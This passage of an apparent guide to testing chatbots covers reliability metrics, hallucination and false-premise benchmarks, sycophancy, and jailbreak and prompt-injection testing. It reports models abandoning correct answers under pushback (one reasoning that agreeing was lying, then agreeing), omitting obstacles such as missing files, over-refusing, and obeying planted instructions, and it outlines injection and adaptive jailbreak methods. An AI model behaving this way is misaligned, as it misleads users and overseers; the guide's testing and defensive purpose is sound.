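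The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. All 18 models scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4, which requires just one correct answer in the 16 attempts, so it barely distinguishes the best model from the worst.

Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of attempts, which the researchers reasonably counted as failures because the questions were harmless. Counting these refusals as correct would raise its family pass^4 from 63.0% to 67.4%. Testers should report refusals separately from wrong answers because the two need different corrections.

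Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). The share is high partly because 58% of the prompts included an image, but images were also harder for the models. The nine highest-ranked models scored 83% to 97% on families with only text and 64% to 89% on families with images.

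Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. A shop that accepts photos of receipts should therefore test its chatbot on them separately, using several photos of the same receipt, and not assume that a higher reasoning setting will fix the errors.

All these scores are lower than they would be on ordinary easy questions because of how the researchers selected the prompts. If models always answered 900 of 1,000 easy questions correctly and got the other 100 wrong 3% of the time, a benchmark made from those 100 would have an error rate of 3%, while the rate on the full set would be 0.3%. The real difference is unknown because nobody measured how many easy questions the researchers would have had to discard.

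The way variants were chosen may also affect the ranking. Of the seven models used to choose them, three were from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the benchmark may contain more of the questions that Google's and Anthropic's models find difficult. Sixteen of the 18 ranked models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, but new models may share weaknesses with their predecessors. The selection could have given OpenAI's models some advantage, although it probably doesn't explain all of GPT-6.2 Astra's lead.

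### Why 16 attempts do not fail independently

The top five models were right about 97% of the time on single attempts. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of failing, they would get all 16 right in only 61.4% of families (0.97¹⁶). They actually did so in 85.8% of families on average, which is much closer to the 88.5% expected from four independent attempts (0.97⁴).

A good model tends to get the same prompt right every time or wrong every time. Suppose a model always gets three of 100 prompts wrong and the other 97 right, so its accuracy on single tries is 97%. If the prompts are grouped into 25 families and the three bad prompts are in different families, the model succeeds completely on 22 families, or 88%. Repeating each prompt a hundred times would not change that result. GPT-6.2 Astra is close to this pattern, with scores of 97.8% on one try and 97.5% on four.

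Failures on different prompts in a family are much closer to independent. Gemini 4 Carbon had a pass^4 of 93.8% on individual prompts, so if its failures were independent, it would score 77.4% on families of four prompts. It scored 80.5%. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one prompt, which suggests that the model could do the task but something about that prompt misled it.

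For the strongest models, then, a tester with time for 16 runs will usually find more failures by trying 16 wordings once than by trying one wording 16 times. Repeats are still necessary for less consistent models. GPT-6 Luna, for example, dropped from 74.8% on one try to 60.9% on four. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and half from prompts it sometimes got right. Asking again can rescue an answer only in the second case. (The same clustering also affects the margin of error.)

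Switching to another company's model may not help either. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed it in 78 of 108 attempts, but failed the other three prompts in only 11 of 324. Such a pattern is a reason to suspect the answer key, but the researchers had checked this family by hand and found no fault.

### When a tool fails

A chatbot that cannot use a tool may admit it, answer from memory without saying so, or invent a result. OpenAI's broken-search-tool test checks only whether the chatbot admits the problem. A correct answer from memory fails if it doesn't say the tool was unavailable, and an answer that does say so passes even if the rest is invented. GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse than GPT-6 Astra on this test, but its 77.8% failure rate doesn't measure how often it invented results.

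Astra's rate stayed fairly low when OpenAI gave it simulated time limits of four minutes to a year, rising from 1.6% to between 2.5% and 3.3%. The ratio between the two models' rates is much less stable. OpenAI first reported a tenfold difference, but after it slightly updated the test, the published rates differed by a factor of about 49. Astra's rate is so small that a rise of one percentage point, from 1.6% to 2.6%, would reduce the ratio from about 49 to 30.

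Later models have not improved on every test of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Additional instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

To measure directly how often the chatbot invents answers, the tester needs questions that it can answer only with the tool. The shop can switch off its order database and ask when a particular parcel will arrive. Any delivery date in the reply is then invented, unless the customer supplied it. The tester should try several kinds of failure, including an error message, a timeout, half a record and an empty result. An empty result is especially hard to interpret because it can mean either that the order does not exist or that the lookup failed, and the chatbot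 may confidently tell a customer that they never bought anything. The tester should also ask the same questions with the database working, in case the chatbot has learned to report a failure whenever somebody asks about a parcel.

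## Testing with false premises and pressure from the user

When a question contains a false premise, such as the headphone customer's belief that sale items can be returned within 30 days, the chatbot should correct it. An answer that leaves the premise uncorrected fails, even if it is fluent and relevant. Those qualities are at least a good sign on most test questions, so false premises need their own test.

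Users can also introduce a false claim later, by disputing a correct answer. A chatbot may correct a user's false claim in its first reply but accept it in its third, so the tester should try false claims both in the opening question and in later turns.

### Building the questions

The easiest false premise to test is that something made up exists. The tester could ask about Model 450 headphones when the shop's range stops at Model 400. The tester doesn't have to research the correct answer, because any battery life the chatbot gives for the Model 450 is invented. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, used this method for 45 of the 100 questions in a test of orthodontic advice.

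Confirming that something doesn't exist takes more care than inventing it. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, June 2026), a benchmark of non-existent terms and events, recombined parts of real names, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", for example. It then searched for the 109,573 candidates in a collection of 3.4 billion documents and removed the 28% that appeared there. A later check with web search still flagged 4.6% of a sample of the final names as real. The shop's tester should search old catalogues too, since a customer may own a discontinued model.

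Next, the tester asks about each name with a neutral question, such as "Do you sell the Model 450?", and with one that presumes the product exists, such as "How long does the Model 450's battery last?" If the chatbot correctly answers no to the first but replies "30 hours" to the second, it had the information it needed and failed to use it.

Each invented item also needs a real control, in this case the same two questions about the Model 400. Otherwise a chatbot that doubts everything will get a perfect score, a particular risk with models trained to abstain more often. One way to prevent this is to give credit only when the chatbot gets both halves of a pair right. A chatbot that denies the existence of 90% of products, real or not, catches 90% of the invented ones but gets only about 9% of the pairs right (0.9 × 0.1). One that catches 80% of the invented products and correctly answers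 95% of the questions about real ones gets about 76% of the pairs right.

Graders should distinguish between correcting a false premise, accepting it, and declining to answer without correcting it. For example, the reply "I don't have battery information for the Model 450" contains nothing false, but if no such headphones exist, the customer will go on looking for them.

Questions about invented names can't cover common false beliefs, which vary by country and language. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) uses questions that contributors wrote in Arabic, including some with common myths and false presuppositions. The shop can find its own examples in customers' emails.

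### Results from PhantomBench

PhantomBench contains 62,411 invented names, from medical terms to the "Dock Hill miners' strike". Jung and Gonen tested six small open-weight models (which anyone can download) on the full set and 17 other models on parts of it. They counted any reply except an abstention as a hallucination.

The hallucination rate averaged 16.2% across the six models for questions about whether the thing exists and 33.4% for questions about what it means. The highest average given in the abstract, 86.7%, is Gemma 3 12B's rate on questions about meaning. Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of only 7.3% across all question types, but it was also one of the models that abstained more often on real concepts.

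Newer or larger models were not reliably better. Gemini 3.6 Flash hallucinated on 6.3% of questions about whether an invented term exists and 41.6% of questions about its meaning. For the earlier Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 6.8% and 37.0%. Llama 3.3 70B treated 51% of the invented terms as real when asked what they meant, about twice the rate of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

A question's presumption that a term exists is probably only part of the explanation. Questions about when something happened or first appeared also presume existence, but the six models' average hallucination rate on them was only 22%. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on 0.9% of questions about the dates of invented terms, compared with 14.3% of questions that simply asked whether the terms exist. Questions about meaning may be easier to answer with something vague and plausible. The grading also matters. PhantomBench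 counts a model as abstaining if it says that a term has no particular date of origin, even if it accepts that the term is real. Some of the rates would be higher if the grading required models to correct the premise.

An abstention can also contain errors. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstaining replies by hand and found false or invented information about related things in 11 of them.

These rates are for models answering from memory. Jung and Gonen noticed that chat products with web search often recognise invented names, probably because the search finds nothing. A shop's chatbot that searches the catalogue has the same advantage if it treats an empty result as a reason for doubt. The results are still relevant to obscure subjects where search finds little. Models' abstention rates on invented names correlated strongly with their rates on rare real concepts (0.78) and only weakly with their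 rates on common ones (0.31). Questions about invented names are therefore an easy, if imperfect, substitute for obscure questions that only a specialist could grade.

### Impossible coding requests

Programmers can ask chatbots for things that do not exist, such as an unpublished software package, or for things that cannot exist, such as a program that shrinks every file without losing information. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, September 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 270 impossible requests and 91 solvable controls. Each control was made by slightly editing an impossible request, for example by replacing an invented package with a real one that does the same job.

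The models wrote code with no basis in reality in 54% of their responses to the impossible requests and refused in 31%. The other 15% were sound answers, such as code that used the right package after the user misspelled its name. The models were not being cautious, since they wrongly refused only one of the 1,547 solvable requests used as controls. They also invented something in 5% of their responses to the controls, often a function that a real package does not have.

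Larger models were much better at recognising impossible tasks but improved less at recognising invented names. The hallucination rate for theoretical impossibilities fell from 84% in the smallest models to 32% in the largest, while the rate for plausible but non-existent packages and features fell only from 88% to 61%. This is probably because textbooks explain why some algorithms are impossible, but there is no published list of packages that don't exist. Models also accepted plausible names far more often than visibly odd ones. They fell for correctly spelled fictional packages for JavaScript 94% of the time and for misspelled names of real packages 14% of the time.

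These inventions are a security risk because an attacker can register a package name that models tend to invent, put malicious code in the package, and wait for programmers to install it.

As in PhantomBench, the hallucination rate varied with the wording, from 64% when the request was for internal documentation to 43% when it came from somebody learning the language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so these rates come from different requests, but the ranking stayed the same after adjusting for the type of request. Putting the same request in both wordings would give a cleaner measurement.

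In 19% of the hallucinations, the model warned that the thing might not exist or might be impossible and then wrote the code anyway. Dasu and colleagues counted these as failures, which seems right for a programmer who copies the code and skips the explanation. But the tester should report these cases separately, because the warning will help some users.

The 54% is a poor estimate for today's best systems because several of the models date from 2023 or 2024, none was a leading closed model, and individual rates ranged from 23% to 90%. A coding assistant should also invent far fewer packages if it looks up each one before recommending it.

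### One false detail in a patient's case

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested false premises in a clinical setting by planting one made-up laboratory test, physical sign or disease in each of 300 otherwise ordinary simulated cases. Examples in HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* include a blood test for "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers counted a hallucination if a model elaborated on the invented detail.

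Across six models, a warning in the prompt reduced the average hallucination rate from 66% to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best model, fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes word choice much less random, made no significant difference.

A warning had an even larger effect on GPT-5 in a follow-up study, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the planted detail in 65% of runs without a warning, but in only 7.67% with a single warning prompt. It was worse than GPT-4o without a warning and apparently much better with one, so a hospital that compared the two models without its own instructions could easily have chosen the wrong one.

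Both models are old, and newer ones may need the warning less. Before adopting such a warning, a hospital should also run the same cases with the invented tests replaced by real but uncommon ones. A model that dismisses a real abnormal result as fictitious could do more harm than one that discusses an invented test.

### When the user disputes the answer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. To measure it, a tester asks a question with a known answer, pushes back on the chatbot's reply, and asks again. The control is the same conversation without the pushback, since some answers change anyway.

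The tester should report two rates:

abandonment rate = right first answers that became wrong / all right first answers

correction rate = wrong first answers that became right / all wrong first answers

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the terms "regressive" and "progressive" sycophancy for these two kinds of change, and points out that the second is not clearly an error. Adding them together can hide the difference between a good chatbot and a bad one, as in this invented example with 200 questions:

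| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right first answers abandoned | 24 of 160 (15%) | 8 of 160 (5%) |
| Wrong first answers corrected | 20 of 40 (50%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| All changed answers | 44 of 200 (22%) | 44 of 200 (22%) |
| Accuracy before pushback | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy after pushback | 78% | 94% |

Sycophancy rates have caused confusion because they can include cases where a chatbot changes a wrong answer to a right one. *PARROT* (2025) reports that a test called SycEval found an overall sycophancy rate of about 58%, but most of the changes were of this kind.

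*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found a similar contrast between two Claude models on arithmetic problems. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points after subtracting the control. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 17 points. Sonnet often responded to pushback by redoing the calculation, while Haiku usually changed its answer without showing any work. In one case, Haiku had worked through 54 steps correctly, but after the pushback it said it was recalculating, showed no calculation, and gave a wrong result.

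The wording of the pushback matters too. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which the bare question "Are you sure?" reversed 46% of answers. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same question changed 4% to 11% of answers, while a false assertion by the user changed 15% to 34%. The tasks differed from those in the 2023 experiment, so newer models may not explain the whole drop from 46%. Huang and Zhang tried both kinds of pushback on moral questions, measuring changes of verdict rather than correctness. The models that yielded most to a contrary opinion were mostly not the ones that yielded most to a bare challenge, so testing only one kind of pushback can produce a misleading ranking.

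Models also changed their answers much more often on questions they had answered inconsistently before any pushback. The tester should therefore include some questions that the chatbot usually, but not always, answers correctly.

### Users who keep insisting

A single line of pushback is a mild test. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied more pressure by having a language model play a user who was sure of a false belief and made a new argument after every reply, for up to 25 turns. Each conversation began with one of 100 questions that contained a false premise. The researchers recorded a collapse when the chatbot asserted the false belief as a general truth in its own voice.

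Their collapse rates include the few questions on which the model did not start with the correct position. The last column below excludes those questions, so it gives the abandonment rate, or how often the model gave up a correct position.

| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns | Right first answers abandoned within 25 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 64% |
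| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 97% |

These figures look far worse than those in the study Hedrih described, where at most 12.3% of responses affirmed a false statement that the user kept repeating. Part of the gap arises because SPINE counts a whole conversation as a failure after one bad reply. A chatbot with an independent 5% chance of giving in on each turn would give in at least once in 72% of 25-turn conversations. SPINE's adaptive simulated user is also harder to resist than a repeated statement. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed within five turns in 20% of conversations with prewritten pushback, compared with 50% with the adaptive user.

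In most cases where the model gave in to the user and the researchers could read its reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct fact. For DeepSeek, this happened in 76 of 92 cases. In one conversation about traffic lights, the reasoning even described agreeing with the user as lying, but the model agreed anyway, so more facts would not have fixed the problem.

The exact rates are less certain than the general pattern. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and also judged the replies, including its own, and a human grader agreed with 86% of its verdicts on a sample from the false-premise conversations. Few customers will argue for 25 turns, so results from the first few turns matter more to the shop. Errors can also accumulate in long conversations without any argument, and a tester can check for this by running friendly conversations of the same length.

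A chatbot that never changed a correct first answer would get a perfect score on SPINE, because the simulated user is always wrong. Sinha (2026) found in *SycoBench-600* that a model that is willing to update its answers does not necessarily update the right ones. The test therefore needs some users who are right. If the shop's chatbot refuses a return, saying the headphones were on sale, and the customer produces a receipt showing the full price, the chatbot should change its answer.

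## Testing with malicious inputs

An attacker may know the rules and want the chatbot to break them, whereas a customer who insists on the wrong return deadline usually believes it. Attackers can keep trying, and one success may be all they need. The tester therefore has to decide who the attacker is and how many tries they get, neither of which matters when testing with typos.

### Who writes the hostile text

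In a jailbreak, the user writes the hostile text and usually puts other people at risk, such as the victims of a fraud that the chatbot helps to plan. A jailbreak can also put the company that runs the chatbot at risk, as when a user gets a shop's chatbot to approve, in writing, a refund that the shop doesn't allow.

In a prompt injection, an outside attacker writes the hostile text, and the user is usually honest and often the victim. A chatbot with access to the user's mailbox might forward private messages to the attacker. A chatbot that can only answer questions might still give the user a false answer.

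Some publications use the terms differently. OpenAI also uses "direct" prompt injection for users' attempts to override the developer's standing instructions. Current models resist these attempts far better than they resist instructions hidden in documents, so averaging the two results would understate the danger of hidden instructions.

### Running a jailbreak test

The tester first defines the forbidden result. For the shop, it could be any reply that promises a refund the rules do not allow, or claims to have approved one. The definition should cover borderline replies, such as a refusal followed by a "sample" approval letter. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) found an attack success rate of 22.6% when they graded the replies to 3,312 attacks as either safe or unsafe. The rate was 52.7% when they weighted the replies by severity and counted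 partial leaks.

Each test prompt must also be a request for something the rules forbid. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from an earlier jailbreak study. They found that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, complying with seven would be borderline, and complying with two was clearly allowed. Answering the two allowed prompts would have made a chatbot look less safe.

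Next, the tester decides what the attacker can do. A visitor to the shop's website can type messages and read the replies but can't see the standing instructions or change the model's settings. Some published attacks require the model's weights, so they matter only for open-weight models. The tester should also set the number of tries and the length of each conversation in advance, because continuing until something works will make almost any chatbot look broken.

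A shop should test its whole chatbot. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Singapore's government technology agency tested two public-facing chatbots as black boxes, looking only at their inputs and outputs. The testers wrote 1,600 basic prompts, then used attack templates to produce another 33,600, or 21 for each basic prompt.

After running the attacks and grading the replies, the tester calculates the attack success rate:

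attack success rate = successful attempts / all attempts

Many publications instead divide by the number of forbidden requests and count a request as a success if any attempt at it worked. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 20 requests, and 12 attempts succeed, all on the same three requests. The success rate is 6% of attempts (12 of 200) or 15% of requests (3 of 20). Both rates are useful, but comparing one chatbot's rate per attempt with another's rate per request would be meaningless.

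Chouldechova and colleagues describe an unfair comparison between two attacks. The newer one had a success rate of 89% with 392 tries at each request, and the older one had 31% with a single try. To test how much repetition achieves by itself, they also sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness turned up, and got at least one forbidden reply for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% with about as many tries, although the two studies used different graders. A tester who gives an attack 50 tries should therefore also send the plain request 50 times, to see how much of the attack's success comes from repetition.

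### Harmless controls

Jailbreak tests also need harmless prompts as controls, because otherwise a chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect score. The best controls closely resemble the attacks. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark on threats to national security and public safety, pairs each of its 500 public attack prompts with a harmless one. Experts wrote four to seven grading questions for each attack to make automatic grading more precise.

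The shop could pair a role-play that pressures the chatbot to approve a refund with a harmless control, in which an employee asks for a role-play to train new staff. If the chatbot refuses both, it has probably learned to avoid role-play rather than forbidden refunds. The tester should report the over-refusal rate, which is the share of controls wrongly refused, next to the attack success rate.

What counts as over-refusal depends on the chatbot's job. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot that receives a message about self-harm. Its operator may want it to decline to discuss the subject, even if the model could answer safely and kindly. The same refusal from a general assistant could be a serious failure.

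OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled more of the harmful requests safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 did, and was less likely to refuse harmless ones or add unnecessary caveats. An improvement on only one of these measures could just mean that the developer had made the model more or less cautious overall.

### Running a prompt-injection test

To test for prompt injection, the tester gives the chatbot a legitimate task and plants hostile text in the material it needs to read. For the shop, the task could be to summarise reviews of some headphones, and the planted text could be a review containing an instruction for AI systems to announce a one-year return period. The chatbot fails if it makes that announcement. The tester may plant text only where a stranger could, which includes reviews but not the shop's help page.

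The tester has to check that the chatbot read the planted text, because a chatbot that never finds the text will pass even if it would have obeyed it. In one of OpenAI's tests, models doing a browsing task could reach a simulated message board that contained improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. Both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them. Since both models nearly always found the board, Astra's better result can't be due to missing it.

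The tester should also report whether the user's real task was still completed. Here are invented results for 200 runs with a planted review:

| | Correct summary | No correct summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored the planted instruction | 150 | 38 |
| Obeyed the planted instruction | 9 | 3 |

The attack success rate is 6% (12 of 200 runs). But only 150 runs, or 75%, gave the user a correct summary and nothing else. If the chatbot does this in 92% of runs without the planted review, the attack spoiled the result in 17% of runs. In most of those, the chatbot gave a worse summary or refused to read the reviews, without making the announcement about returns. An attacker who only wants to make the shop's chatbot useless would count these runs as successes too.

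Some documents contain instructions that the chatbot should follow. For example, a customer may ask it to go through the steps in the headphone manual. Tasks like this are good controls, because a chatbot that ignores every instruction in a document would pass the injection test but fail these tasks.

### Planted text that aims at a false answer

Most published tests of malicious inputs count dangerous help or harmful actions, but few count false answers. One exception is the exercise in *Guarding the Guardrails*, by Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, where triggering hallucinations was one of the attackers' nine tasks.

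Planted text can cause a false answer even if it contains no instructions. For example, a fake page styled like the shop's website could state that sale items have a 60-day return period. A filter that searches for hidden commands will not flag the page, and the chatbot may repeat the claim because it is designed to answer from the text it finds.

To measure this, the tester puts false pages into a private copy of the material the chatbot searches, because planting them on the public web could mislead real people. The tester asks ordinary questions, grades the answers as in any accuracy test, and then repeats the questions without the false pages. If 14% of answers are wrong with the false pages and 3% without, the planted pages account for 11 percentage points. It also helps to vary whether the search returns the shop's real page alongside the fake one. The chatbot has to recognise which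 source has authority over the shop's rules when both appear, and should say that it couldn't find the official policy when only the fake one does.

The control is a test in which the policy has actually changed. If the shop extends its return period and updates the help page, the chatbot should give the new rule. A chatbot that always repeats the old answer will pass every test that uses a false page, but it will give the wrong answer once the policy changes.

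Full Fact ran a more realistic version of this test by asking chatbots about false claims already circulating online. But the fact-checkers could not control which pages the chatbots read, so a correct answer may only mean that the false page ranked too low for the chatbot to read it.

### Fixed prompts, simulated attackers and people

Testers can send a chatbot attacks from a fixed list, have another model carry on a hostile conversation with it, use a program that adapts its attacks to the chatbot's defences, or ask people to attack it.

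A fixed list of malicious prompts takes little effort to run, and everyone can use the same one. It works well for checking whether an update has reopened an old weakness. The standard lists of 2024, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, made studies easier to compare. But developers have since had plenty of time to train models on those prompts or similar ones, so a good score on an old list shows only that old attacks no longer work.

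Multi-turn attacks can expose weaknesses that single messages miss, since a conversation can move gradually towards the forbidden result. The network company Cisco tested 15 models with single messages and with multi-turn conversations. GPT-5.4's attack success rate rose from 2.74% with single messages to 24.68% over several turns, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. But Nova Lite's rate was about 35 percentage points lower over several turns, so testers can't estimate a multi-turn rate by adding a fixed amount to the single-message rate. Settings also affected the results. Turning on reasoning lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate by about 45 points.

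*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, covering 7,826 harmful aims. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The models resisted most attacks, and fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working. Most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses each refusal to choose what to try next. The models would have looked almost invulnerable if the test had included only the fixed disguises.

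Automated attackers can make huge numbers of attempts, but they tend to search among methods they have been given, while people can invent new ones. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students attack a small Italian-English model in two-hour sessions, which produced 1,364 conversations with an average of about three hostile messages each. Such an exercise is good for discovering kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated. Its success rate depends as much on the attackers' expertise and time as on the model.

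In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on expert testing, Davies reported that their team had found universal jailbreaks, methods that work across many harmful requests, in every leading model it tested, but that the effort required had risen sharply. One expert's success proves that a weakness exists, but even a whole team's failure shows only that finding one takes more time or skill than the team had.

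### Results for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with the production filters off, using a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models, including GPT-Red, had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra refused at high rates, and more often than GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older models because the attackers had developed the prompts against models like them.

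Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This tests whether Astra resists attacks in general or only those from attackers used in training. OpenAI reports that, on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%.

The multi-turn test is stricter. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attacks, which is pass^k applied to safety. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

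OpenAI's prompt-injection figures come from GPT-Red and from Gray Swan, a security company that ran 1,810 selected attacks on coding, computer-use and other tool-using tasks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) includes most of the figures for Sol under GPT-Red's attacks. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
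| --- | --- | --- |
| User tries to override instructions (GPT-Red) | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Instructions hidden in outside content (GPT-Red) | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Instructions hidden in outside content (Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 tries) | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Astra's rate of following hidden instructions was 18 times lower than Sol's in GPT-Red's attacks, but only about three times lower in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train its models to resist injections, which may explain part of the difference. Gray Swan's result is probably the better guide to how well Astra will resist attacks from strangers.

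The 8.5% is also ambiguous because it doesn't show how the successful attacks were spread across scenarios. If every try in every scenario had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% over 15 tries would mean about 0.6% per try. If attacks always succeeded in a few scenarios and never in the others, the rate for a single try would also be 8.5%. A company needs to know which case is closer to the truth, because in the second it could look for the vulnerable scenarios and fix them.

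Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an outside comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four companies' models and estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost over $14,000.

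Sol resisted attacks in FAR.AI's testing but refused only 59% of OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks. The most likely explanation is that FAR.AI set out to measure all of a developer's safeguards, including filters, while OpenAI tested the model without them. OpenAI's prompts may also have been harder for Sol.

Expressing robustness as a cost is useful because the cost already accounts for the number of tries. But FAR.AI's estimates assume a low-effort attacker. Expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models, and FAR.AI withheld some attacks, so the true costs for a skilled attacker are probably lower.

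### The Security Cube study

A single attack success rate leaves out a lot, even when calculated correctly. In May 2026, *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attacks and five defences using a framework called Security Cube. Besides success rates, the framework measures whether an attack works consistently, whether it transfers to other models, how much it costs, and how a defence affects ordinary answers. The ten models tested date from 2023 to 2025, so the rates are out of date, but there is no reason to think the measurement problems have gone away.

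Testing with only one attack can mislead testers about which model is safer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same average attack success rate, at 23.2% and 23.6%. But one attack succeeded 1% of the time against Claude and 64% against Gemini, and another succeeded 79.5% of the time against Claude and 27% against Gemini.

The attack with the highest average success rate, 66.6%, was also the least consistent. Xu and colleagues used it to generate ten prompts for each of 12 questions, and every question produced both successes and failures, so a tester would learn little about any question from a single try. Token use also varied between attacks, from about 900 to 444,000.

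To compare defences, Xu and colleagues calculated the share of successful attacks that each one eliminated:

defence success rate = (success rate without the defence − success rate with it) / success rate without it

The tests covered two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The strongest defence overall was a filter that examines the model's internal activity while it reads the prompt. For 11 of the 13 attacks, it stopped at least 96% of otherwise successful attempts. It stopped only 20% to 49% for the other two, one of which works over several turns and the other through less common languages. Against Mistral, the multi-turn attack still succeeded about half the time. Adding a safety reminder to the standing instructions stopped 62% to 100% of otherwise successful attempts on Llama but 0% to 78% on Mistral, so a shop can't assume that a reminder that works on one model will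 work on another.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether the defences worsened answers to harmless questions. A defence that rewrites the model's answers made some correct answers wrong and added about 30 seconds, while the filters reduced accuracy little or not at all. But the harmless questions were mostly about mathematics and logic, which a filter is unlikely to mistake for attacks. Harmless questions about medicines or computer security would have tested over-refusal better.

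### Testing each layer separately

Chatbots often have several layers of protection, and one layer can hide the failure of another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a clear recent example. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests models for risks of biological misuse, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before the public release.

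One of its tests contains requests for help with evading the safety checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI supplied versions of the model with different safeguards, which refused these requests at very different rates:

| Version | Refused |
| --- | --- |
| No biological safeguards at all | 0% |
| Early version, outer filters off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, outer filters off | 100% |
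| Versions with full production safeguards | 100% |

Earlier models had refused every request on this test even with the filters off, so the 2.1% was a surprise. SecureBio reported it on 30 October, and OpenAI provided new versions on 6 November.

The production filters blocked every request throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. But someone who saw only the 2.1% figure might have wrongly concluded that any ChatGPT user could get this help. The model's own refusals matter because an attacker may get past the filters, and because OpenAI can turn them off for customers it trusts. In either case, the early version would have had almost no protection left against these requests.

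The model refused 2.1% of the time, but not all of its other responses gave dangerous help. In some, it replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and continued from there. SecureBio still considered this a risk, since the user could apply the same advice to the original sequence.

After a correction this fast, the tester should check that the model has not just learned to refuse anything that resembles the test. New requests with the same aim would show whether the correction works beyond the original test, and harmless biology questions would show whether the model now refuses too much. SecureBio's separate refusal benchmark, BioTIER, includes harmless questions for this purpose.

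The shop can test its layers in the same way. It can run the attacks with the filter on and off, and it can also send attacks and ordinary customer messages directly to the filter and count how many of each the filter blocks.

### What repeated tries do to a low rate

If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is:

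1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The other 37% is the chance that 100 tries produce no success and the tester reports a rate of zero. The next table repeats the calculation for other rates, including the average success rates OpenAI measured for hidden instructions on GPT-5.6 Sol (3.77%) and GPT-6 Astra (0.21%).

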